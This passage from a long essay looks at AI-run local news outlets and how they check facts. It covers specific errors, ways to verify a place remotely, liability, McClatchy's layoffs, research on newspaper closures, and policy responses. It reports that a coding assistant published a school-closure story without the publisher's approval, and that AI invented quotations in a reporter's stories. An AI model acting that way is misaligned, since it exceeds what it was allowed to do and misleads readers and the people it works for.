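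De Leon wrote a modest story and stated in it that the contact didn't mean a Costco was coming. An automated site could easily have turned the same rumour into an announcement. But some of this work was well within a model's abilities. De Leon's questions drew on a February presentation by town staff, which software could have found, and the spokesman replied by email. An agent might have received the same answers if the town had been willing to write to it. The town had some reason to cooperate, since officials who want a Costco don't mind people knowing they are trying to get one.

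### Items that nobody reads first

De Leon doesn't check everything this way. His site also sends out a morning brief that combines its own reports with official releases and other outlets' stories, and nobody reads the finished brief before it goes out. The lead item in the December 2 edition, *Tucson council rejects photo radar contract 6-1* (2026), credited the news of the vote to the local television station KVOA. KVOA's journalists had presumably checked the vote already, so the brief benefited from their work. The same software would have less to draw on in a town with no television station. Prism News depends on other people's checking in much the same way.

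The brief also reported that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said a data center SpaceX had proposed could use nearly 20% of the state's power supply. That is an extraordinary amount for one site, so an editor might have asked whether she meant average or maximum use, and whether the site would generate its own electricity. The statement may well be right, but an automatic roundup will repeat it in the same way even if it is wrong.

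Labels can make it safer to publish items unread. De Leon's listing for a county food permit, for example, states that a permit isn't the same as a restaurant opening and that no model produced the item. A simple program that copies permits can't invent a grand opening. It also can't detect that the owner gave up last week, but the label gives readers a fair idea of how far to rely on the item.

In De Leon's worst reported mistake, a coding assistant published a feature about proposed school closures without his specific approval. The feature included a school that the district had already removed from its list. The Sam Ellis Show doesn't explain how the school got into the story, but it could have come from an earlier version of the list. In that case, the article could have matched an official source and still alarmed parents for no reason.

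De Leon withdrew the story and put a replacement at the same web address without a note about the earlier version, so parents who had read the first one had no easy way to learn that it was wrong. He now requires the assistant to get explicit approval before it changes anything readers can see. This prevents another unapproved story, but he still has to check the date himself to catch an outdated list.

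He has also tried using software to request confirmation. At The Raytrace, his site about video games, he let it decide whether to email a company. It sent two requests about one story to a game company's merchandise help desk, and another about a story he had already dropped. The software now looks for a press address and checks whether an earlier request to the same company is still open. If it can't decide whether to send an email, it leaves it in the drafts folder. A local outlet would need these ordinary fixes too, because a question about a bridge is no use if it goes to the parks department.

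### False stories and their corrections

The best-known American failures are from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker. They are poor evidence of how often current models invent things, but they show several ways a false story can get past a newsroom.

On Christmas Eve 2023, the news app NewsBreak published an article about a shooting on Christmas Day in Bridgeton, New Jersey. No such shooting had taken place, and the date alone should have kept the article from being published. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the local police had called the article entirely false on December 27. NewsBreak removed it on December 28 and blamed the website that had supplied the content. A call to the police would have caught the error, but comparing the article with that website would not have.

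Hoodline, a network of local news sites that uses AI to produce articles, made a different mistake in October 2024. A headline accused the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, of murder, when the district attorney had charged someone else with it. The software had apparently named the office that announced the charge instead of the person facing it. Hoodline corrected the article and blamed a typographical error. The source was right, so an editor who compared it with the headline would have caught the mistake quickly.

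Aaron Pelczar, a reporter at the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming who was new to journalism, used AI to help write his stories, and it produced quotations from people he had never interviewed. Hanson (2024) reports in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* that the newspaper's review found seven stories with invented quotations from six people. One article about a parade ended with an explanation of how to structure a news story.

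CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival Powell Tribune, became suspicious of the phrasing and began calling the people quoted. The governor's staff learned about two fabricated or partly fabricated quotations only when he called them. The Enterprise's editor, Chris Bacon, found the quotations very believable, and some of the people quoted told him they sounded like things they would say, so an editor couldn't have relied on the quotations sounding wrong.

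A program that checks every quotation against a transcript would have rejected the fakes, since there was no transcript. But it would also have rejected real quotations from any interview that a reporter hadn't recorded. A newspaper using such a program therefore has to ask its reporters to record their calls or have someone check the unrecorded quotations by hand. Bacon apologised in an editorial for failing to catch the false quotations. The paper had no AI policy, and he said he would write one.

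The mistakes publishers have described in 2026 are mostly smaller. Moj Kraj, a Croatian AI outlet, covers more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources. Its software writes about 100 drafts a day and scores them on qualities such as neutrality, and only 20 to 30 score high enough to appear. In November it published an obituary of a film educator, Miroslav Klarić, with the wrong day of death. One source gave Friday and another Saturday. The Sam Ellis Show reports that the software found support for Friday and missed the disagreement. The publisher, Tihomir Jauk, corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted him.

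This kind of mistake is fairly easy to reduce. A checking agent can search for sources that contradict a statement as well as sources that support it, and hold the article if it finds a contradiction. It would still have to find out which day was right, perhaps from the family or the association. If every source had given Friday, the search would have missed the mistake.

A less excusable case from Italy concerns the website We-News, which imitates a traditional newsroom with invented journalists. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* describes a story about Corsico that carried an artificial image of a beautiful seaside view. Anyone who had visited Corsico or looked at a map would have noticed the mistake, because the town is on the edge of Milan, more than 100 kilometres from the sea.

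These cases don't show an error rate, because they include only published mistakes. To measure one, a researcher could take 200 articles from several AI outlets, check every statement against its source, then call the people and visit the places involved. Doing the same for 200 articles by human reporters would show whether AI outlets do worse, and on which check.

### Checking a place without visiting it

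A reporter who doubted the public works director could drive to Mill Road and look at the bridge, but an outlet run from another state needs another way to see it. At a conference described in Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026*, the journalist Kevin-Alerechi argued that AI can't take reporters' jobs because reporters can go to the field, while "AI cannot give you data that is not already available." That is true of a model on its own, but an outlet can ask someone for a photograph, buy an image or pay a person to go.

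| Substitute for a visit | What it could show about the bridge | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' photographs | Whether the barriers are gone | When and where someone took the picture |
| Public traffic cameras | Whether cars are crossing now | Most small bridges, which have no camera |
| Satellite images | Whether the road across is complete | Anything under the bridge or below cloud |
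| Sensors | Water level, or strain on the structure | Anything that nobody installed a sensor to measure |
| A paid local checker | What a reporter would see at the site | Whether the repair is sound |

Residents' photographs are the cheapest of these, but also the easiest to fake now that anyone can generate a convincing picture. A newsroom can guard against fakes by asking two people who don't know each other for a specific photograph, such as one taken from the north bank that includes the speed limit sign. The time and location stored in an image file can help, but people can edit them, and many apps delete them.

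Satellite images are better for checking large changes than small repairs. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of ten metres, so a two-lane bridge may be about one pixel wide. These images can show that a developer has cleared a forest, which would be useful on a zoning beat. Commercial images are sharp enough to show individual cars, but neither kind will show rust under a bridge's deck.

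Sensors can be better than a visit for checking an official's claim about something measurable. If a county manager says that a creek never reached flood level overnight, a river gauge can show how high the water was throughout the night, while a reporter who arrives the next morning can see only mud. But someone must have already installed a gauge in the right place.

A model might misread even a good picture, for example by overlooking a barrier at the far end of the bridge and reporting that the road is open. An editor could ask the model the same question several times, with photographs from different angles, and look at the pictures herself if the answers differ. If she had only one bridge to check, it would be quicker to look at the pictures herself from the start.

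A paid local checker comes closest to replacing a reporter's visit. An outlet could buy an hour of checking every day for $7,300 a year at the $20 an hour that Indianapolis pays its Documenters. The checker could photograph the bridge, walk across it and talk to the people who live beside it. One of them might mention that the county had closed it again on Tuesday. Reporters visit places in large part to get this sort of information, which a camera would not provide.

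An hour of checking a day would cover only a few statements, so the outlet would need to choose them well. A checker who has never read the budget may not know what to ask about the bridge. Neither a checker nor a reporter can tell by looking whether a repair will last, so an engineer's written assessment or an inspection report is better evidence on that question than a visit.

### Who answers for an error

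Nobody can sue software, and it loses nothing by apologising. When no person has read an article, whoever chose to publish it unread is responsible. Some publishers accept this. "Responsibility for what goes out today is mine," Salmeri told Kahn. He also decides on corrections and withdrawals himself, since he doesn't want the system to judge its own conduct. Ryan Merket of RuntimeWire says his responsibility begins before an article exists, when he sets the standards and decides what the software may publish automatically.

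This is a reasonable position, and it puts the blame in the right place. A publisher who lets software report murder charges without reading the copy has made a worse decision than one who lets it list road closures. But accepting responsibility after an error is easier than checking beforehand. Abu-Fadel reports that at Journal Métro in Montreal, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human employee and verifies every AI draft before publication. If he misses something, someone can at least ask him what he checked. In Cody, Pelczar insisted that his mistakes shouldn't reflect on his editors, but Bacon disagreed, writing that it "was my job" to catch the false quotations.

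American defamation law was written with human publishers in mind. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, a public official who sues has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If nobody read the article before it was published, the official can't show that the publisher knew it was false and would have to argue that publishing unread accusations was itself reckless. It isn't clear how often courts would agree. A private resident generally has an easier case, because she usually needs to prove only carelessness.

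The law also treats the two kinds of check differently. Most states protect a fair and accurate report of an official meeting, even if what someone said there was false. If a council member wrongly accuses a contractor of fraud, an outlet that reports the accusation accurately will often be safe from a lawsuit, even if it didn't ask the contractor for a reply. An AI outlet therefore has a legal reason to make its articles match the recording, but much less reason to find out whether the accusation is true.

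Citizen Portal leaves part of the checking to its readers. A notice on its *Mayor and council enter executive session to review city clerk finalists* (2026) warns that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the full video. Few people who read a summary instead of watching a meeting will then watch the meeting to check the summary. The video would also have been little help with the main subject in this case, because the Tucson council discussed the finalists in closed session for about 30 minutes, then came back and voted to proceed.

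Readers have even fewer ways to check a story when the reporter is invented. An Italian news site presented Martina Fogli as its correspondent for the province of Ferrara, but *Anche a Ferrara la giornalista virtuale che firma le notizie* (2026) reported that she was an AI creation and that the site employs no human journalists. If she had wrongly accused a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper couldn't have called her or found her at the next council meeting. Italy's national journalists' union complained to the communications regulator.

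## What happens to local government when reporters are cut

On September 10, 2026, the newspaper chain McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and other media workers at 17 publications. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The News Tribune in Tacoma lost the reporter who covered city hall and local schools.

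The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) describes the other jobs cut at each paper. The Bradenton Herald in Florida kept one editor and two reporters, none of whom covers local government. In Pennsylvania, the Centre Daily Times laid off the reporter responsible for 34 of Centre County's 35 municipalities. One person could not have attended many of their council meetings, so coverage was thin even before the layoffs. The paper also laid off the reporter who covered State College, the county's largest municipality, during the borough's first major rewrite of its zoning code in more than 50 years.

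McClatchy's management argued that spending on local reporting hadn't paid off. Greg Farmer, its head of local news, told staff that the company had kept up its spending on local reporters for five years because it believed this would strengthen the business. An internal analysis found that consumer revenue had fallen 41% while local news expenses stayed flat, according to *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026). Those figures can't show what a city hall reporter was worth to the company, because revenue might have fallen further without one.

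### Whether AI caused the layoffs

The union accused McClatchy of putting its effort into replacing skilled employees' work with AI. The timing made this easy to believe. Earlier in the year McClatchy had introduced a "content scaling agent," which turns reporters' articles into new versions. In June, executives warned reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*

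The agent can't have taken over the Tacoma beat, because newsrooms have mainly used it to summarise articles that staff had already written. If no reporter covers the council, the agent has nothing to summarise.

McClatchy may still have spent money on AI that it could have spent on reporters. At a staff meeting in November, executives presented a plan to use AI agents in daily work across the company and launch four new websites about crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport. The chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said the plan would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and provide cash to keep the company in business, according to Nieman Lab, which obtained audio of the meeting. McClatchy hasn't said how much it spends on AI, so outsiders can't tell how many reporters' salaries it would have covered.

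AI may also have hurt the company's revenue. Executives said at the same meeting that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17% and unique visitors by 39% in a year. Many publishers blame AI answers in search results for lost visitors, because people who have read the answer have less reason to click on the article. McClatchy's figures don't separate the effect of AI answers from other causes.

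McClatchy's finance chief said that debt payments already consume much of the company's profit, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance, not AI.

Based on public information, falling revenue and debt explain the layoffs better than AI does, though AI may be part of the reason revenue fell. McClatchy's reply to an information request from the Idaho union seems to contradict this, because it said that inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs. But American labor law often lets a union demand financial records from an employer that claims in bargaining that it can't pay, so companies have good reason to avoid saying so.

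### The price of a bond

A publisher deciding whether to keep a city hall reporter counts subscriptions. Residents who don't subscribe may also benefit if officials waste less of their tax money when a reporter is watching, but the publisher can't charge them for that.

Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, looked for this benefit in local governments' borrowing costs. Counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds, and investors demand more interest from borrowers they consider risky or know little about. The researchers identified 204 cases between 1996 and 2015 in which a county with three or fewer daily newspapers lost one. They compared bonds issued at least three years after each loss with bonds from other counties in the same state and year, adjusting for each bond's credit rating and length, and for local population and income.

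Losing a newspaper raised the interest rate on new bonds by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. The rise was 10.6 basis points for revenue bonds, which a project such as a hospital repays from its own income.

Suppose a town borrows $10 million for ten years and repays the principal at the end. An extra 5.5 basis points of interest would cost it $5,500 a year, or $55,000 over the life of the loan. If the town had issued a revenue bond, the total extra cost would be about $106,000.

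The study is better known for a larger figure, $650,000 per bond issue. Gao and colleagues got this by applying ten basis points, which is close to the result for revenue bonds, to an average issue of $65 million over ten years. With the average effect of 5.5 basis points, the same calculation gives about $358,000, or $36,000 a year, which is still a good part of a local reporter's salary.

A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and worry investors, so the researchers compared each county that lost a newspaper with a neighbour of similar size that had its own and hadn't lost one. Borrowing costs rose by 7.3 basis points more in the counties that had lost a newspaper. They found no significant effect from closures in counties with more than three newspapers, where the remaining papers could presumably cover the same governments.

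Their third test used Craigslist, the classified advertising site, which took revenue from newspapers as it spread from city to city. Closures linked to its arrival raised borrowing costs by four to six basis points. These tests make it unlikely that the local economy explains the whole effect, but they can't rule out every difference between a county that lost its paper and its neighbor.

After a newspaper closed, the number of government employees rose by about four per 1,000 residents, tax revenue by about $85 per resident and the county deficit by about $53 per resident. More employees aren't necessarily a sign of waste, since a county might have hired nurses, but a larger deficit despite higher tax revenue is harder to defend.

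### Mayors without challengers

Rubado and Jennings (2019), in *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*, studied newspapers that stayed open with fewer staff, which is closer to what happened at McClatchy. They matched 11 California newspapers to 46 cities and compared newsroom staffing each year with the following year's mayoral elections, covering 246 races between 1994 and 2014. Over roughly that period, the average newsroom shrank from 92 people to 38.

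After deeper cuts to reporting staff, fewer candidates ran for mayor, winners had larger margins of victory, and more incumbents ran unopposed. Turnout also seemed to fall, but the evidence for that was weaker.

This study is weaker evidence of causation than the one on bonds. It covers only 11 newspapers, and a city in decline might lose both advertisers and ambitious candidates. It also counts everyone in the newsroom, including sports reporters, so it can't show how much of the effect came from losing people who covered city hall.

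Rubado's explanation, given in a radio interview that WYSO (2019) carried, is that potential challengers need to know the mayor is doing badly to "get up the nerve" to run. Losing a newspaper may also make it harder for a challenger to become known. Some journalists told the researchers that their papers used to host debates and publish detailed election guides, but had mostly stopped.

Several newspapers in the study belong to McClatchy, including The Fresno Bee and The Sacramento Bee, which both lost staff again in September. Another, the Merced Sun-Star, had one full-time reporter for a city of about 90,000 people by July 2026, according to Poynter (2026). The study's data end in 2014, so it can't show whether cuts still do the same damage in a newsroom this small.

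### Which part of the newspaper mattered

A newspaper summarises meetings, investigates officials, prints candidates' views and gives residents somewhere to complain. Software can summarise meetings cheaply. Summaries from AI outlets could bring borrowing costs back down if they rose because nobody was summarising meetings any more, but would help much less if they rose because officials no longer feared an investigation.

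The number of articles probably wasn't what mattered. In the years before they closed, the newspapers in the bond study each published about 150 articles a year that mentioned local government and a budget. An AI outlet could easily produce that many, which is about three a week.

Some of the effect came through investors. After a closure, prices for the same bond varied about 5% more between trades, a sign that buyers and sellers knew less about what it was worth. Software could plausibly help here, because an investor in Boston considering a bond from a small Texas water district would welcome a reliable summary of its budget, audits and board meetings, even if it was dull.

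The changes in hiring and deficits are harder to explain that way and look more like a watchdog effect. The larger rise for revenue bonds also fits a watchdog effect, because Gao and colleagues argue that project income is easier to misuse than tax revenue and that investigative reporters can expose the misuse. They didn't measure how much investigative reporting each newspaper did, so this explanation is an interpretation of the numbers.

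Bell, California, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. Its city manager's salary, which became a scandal in 2010, had started at $72,000 in 1993 and grown more than tenfold through large, regular raises. Software that read every contract might have caught the raises early if the city had released the real contracts. A summary of council meetings would have revealed the raises only if someone had mentioned them there.

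Journalists at the California newspapers also described a loss of early coverage of development plans, which software could restore. Jennings and Rubado (2019) interviewed 11 reporters and editors for *Newspaper Decline and the Effect on Local Government Coverage*. A former editor said that residents used to learn from the paper about a subdivision planned behind their back fence while there was still time to object. With fewer staff, the paper reported such plans only when they reached the council for final approval. The plans appeared earlier in planning commission agendas, which the editor said nobody but a newspaper reporter reads. An AI agent can read these agendas every week and email people who live near a proposed development.

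Others talked about how officials behave, and one reporter thought corruption would be easier now because officials "know no one is really watching." This is an informed opinion, but the reporter can't know about corruption that nobody caught. Officials might also feel watched by software, especially if it had already exposed someone in the next town. That would presumably depend on whether they expected anyone to read its findings and act on them.

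Two other findings in the bond study are discouraging for AI outlets. Closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use, so online sources at the time didn't make up for the lost newspaper. And when a county gained a newspaper, borrowing costs fell by only one basis point, which could have been chance. The new papers were mostly small, while many that closed were decades old. The comparison with AI outlets is only a rough guide, though, because the internet of 1996 to 2015 had nothing like an automatic summary of every council meeting.

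The direct test would follow towns before and after an AI outlet opens. In their bond study, Gao and colleagues started measuring three years after a closure. The newest AI outlets, Alaska News and Daily News, both launched in 2026, so equivalent results for them couldn't arrive before 2029. Researchers could look sooner at measures such as how many people file to run for council or how often a board closes its meetings.

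McClatchy's layoffs could help researchers separate the effects of different kinds of reporting on local government. Tacoma lost its city hall coverage, while The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters. Two cities are too few to compare, but the company cut different jobs in many places on the same day, which researchers seldom get to study.

### What VoicesView can and can't show

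In the VoicesView experiment (Yan and colleagues, November 2026), more residents felt heard by local government after using an AI tool to read public comments. The share who thought commenters at meetings advocate for issues the residents themselves cared about also rose, from 49% to 62%.

The study had only 72 participants, so the rise from 28% to 46% in those who felt heard amounts to about 13 people. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the change came from the tool. Participants may have answered differently the second time because they had just spent a session thinking about local government, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Yan and colleagues could have learned more by giving half the participants the city's minutes or a newspaper article about the same issue instead.

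The conditions also favoured the tool. Both cities publish their recordings, and the home page suggested four broad issues for which the researchers had chosen the comments themselves and prepared the summary in advance. For any other issue a participant typed in, the software had to find the comments itself. In the researchers' evaluation, about 84% of the comments it found were relevant, so a typical set of ten would include one or two that weren't.

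Even a perfect version of this experiment would not measure what governments paid or who ran for office, as the newspaper studies did. Residents could feel better about a council that is getting worse. If a mayor is wasting money, a tool that leaves people feeling heard could even make them less likely to challenge her.

### Whether readers trust AI-made news

Officials have less to fear from articles that readers don't believe. In a 2024 survey across 28 countries and territories that Yan and colleagues cite, 36% of people were comfortable with news made mostly by humans with some help from AI, but only 19% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under human oversight. People were even less comfortable when the subject was politics. Editors at Alaska News read most articles after publication, which is probably less oversight than many of the people surveyed had in mind.

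Americans are also wary. About half of adults expected AI to harm the news in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Both surveys are getting old for this subject, and people may have become more used to AI since.

People use AI news more readily than their survey answers suggest. PatchAM, a free AI newsletter from the local news network Patch, has nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities, Columbia Journalism Review reported. That averages only about 70 per community, but they all chose to sign up. However, readers don't need to trust a newsletter much to use it for events and headlines. They can forgive a wrong concert time, but would want better evidence before believing that the mayor had steered a contract to a friend.

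### Prism News and the supply of reporting

PatchAM relies heavily on collecting what others have published. Prism News went further. It ran more than 200 AI-generated publications. The one for Grand Traverse County, in northern Michigan, took stories from local outlets, altered them slightly and published them under new bylines. Howard found that the bylines belonged to invented people, nearly 40 of them across the network.

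*The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* quotes a press release in which Prism said it had been "built to address" the gap left by thousands of lost newspapers. Prism's method made this nearly impossible because a service that rewrites local reporting has very little material in a county with no newsrooms. It works best in counties that already have several, which need it least.

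Generative AI can also weaken the newsrooms it depends on. Suppose a radio station pays a reporter for two days to find out why a county road project is late. A site that uses AI to rewrite news can publish the findings a few minutes later for a few cents, and some readers will go there instead. American copyright law protects the reporter's wording but not the facts, so a careful rewrite may well be legal. If the station loses so much income that it cuts the reporter, neither outlet will have that reporter's next story.

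Stations can't always complain when a site rewords their stories. One site reworded a Michigan Public story, keeping the same sources and quotations, and the station's news director told Young that this was the first time there was nobody to contact.

Prism shut down its whole network in August 2026, after only a few months, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (2026). The county didn't lose any reporting, because Prism hadn't been doing any, but a town that relied on such a site could have suddenly lost its only convenient source of local news.

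McClatchy's content scaling agent has the same weakness inside a single company. It can turn one article about the Boise city council into several, but with 10 of the Statesman's 18 reporters gone, it will have fewer articles to start from. An outlet that works from council recordings doesn't need anyone to report the meeting first, but it still depends on reporters for anything that wasn't said at the meeting.

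### Contracts, labels and subsidies

Union contracts were among the first formal limits on AI in local newsrooms. At the end of June 2026, journalists at the Idaho Statesman and four McClatchy newspapers in Washington ratified a three-year contract that bars the company from using AI to replace staff or reduce their hours. McClatchy must also tell readers when it publishes AI-generated content, according to KNKX (2026).

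Ten weeks later, McClatchy laid off a third of the unionised staff at those five papers, according to a union count reported by KIVI. The contract covers replacement by AI, but the company gave a different reason for the layoffs. The Sacramento Bee's contract has a similar gap. It says introducing AI can't directly lead to layoffs, but Ariane Lange, a reporter there, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026) that the word "directly" leaves a lot of room.

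The Idaho clause may be more useful after the layoffs. Bryan Clark, a Statesman columnist who lost his job, said the union would quickly seek arbitration if McClatchy used AI to do the dismissed employees' work. A union would struggle to prove why an executive cut a job in September, but it could much more easily show that AI articles about the city council started appearing in December, particularly if the company has to label them.

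Legislators have concentrated on labels and human review. New York's FAIR News Act, as introduced in early 2026, would require news organisations to label material substantially created by generative AI and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. The review requirement would matter more than the label because it would stop outlets from publishing articles unread, which is how many AI outlets keep their costs down.

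Publishers could challenge such a law under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print candidates' replies to criticism, partly because it interfered with editors' judgment. A court might see compulsory review as a similar intrusion, or as an ordinary safety rule for a new product. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. It requires a label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

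With a label, Prism's readers would have known what they were reading. Neither a label nor a review would put a reporter back in Tacoma's city hall, because that takes money.

Some governments already help pay for local reporting. New York's 2024 budget created a tax credit worth $30 million a year for three years, which covers half of the first $50,000 of a local journalist's pay. In 2022, California gave the University of California, Berkeley, $25 million to place early-career reporters in local newsrooms. In Britain, the BBC uses its public funding to pay for about 165 reporters who cover councils for local news companies, and other outlets can use their stories.

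The British program comes closest to funding the beats that McClatchy cut, because it pays specifically for council reporting. Any such subsidy has to keep politicians from using it to punish unfriendly coverage. New York's credit does this fairly well by using a formula, so no official chooses which newsrooms get the money. It also pays per journalist, because a subsidy paid per article would now go mostly to whoever used software to produce the most articles.

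Supporters of subsidies often cite the bond study. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* applies an extra 8.6 basis points to each state's borrowing in proportion to the share of its population that lives in a news desert. The group campaigns for public funding, and its total is less reliable than the study behind it. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of a county losing a daily newspaper, and they excluded counties that had none throughout the period they studied. Many of today's news deserts may be counties of that kind, where nobody has measured the effect.

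A subsidy also has to change what the employer does. New York's credit of $25,000 per journalist could persuade a small weekly to hire someone it could almost afford, but a chain with heavy debts might take the same money for reporters it was going to keep anyway.
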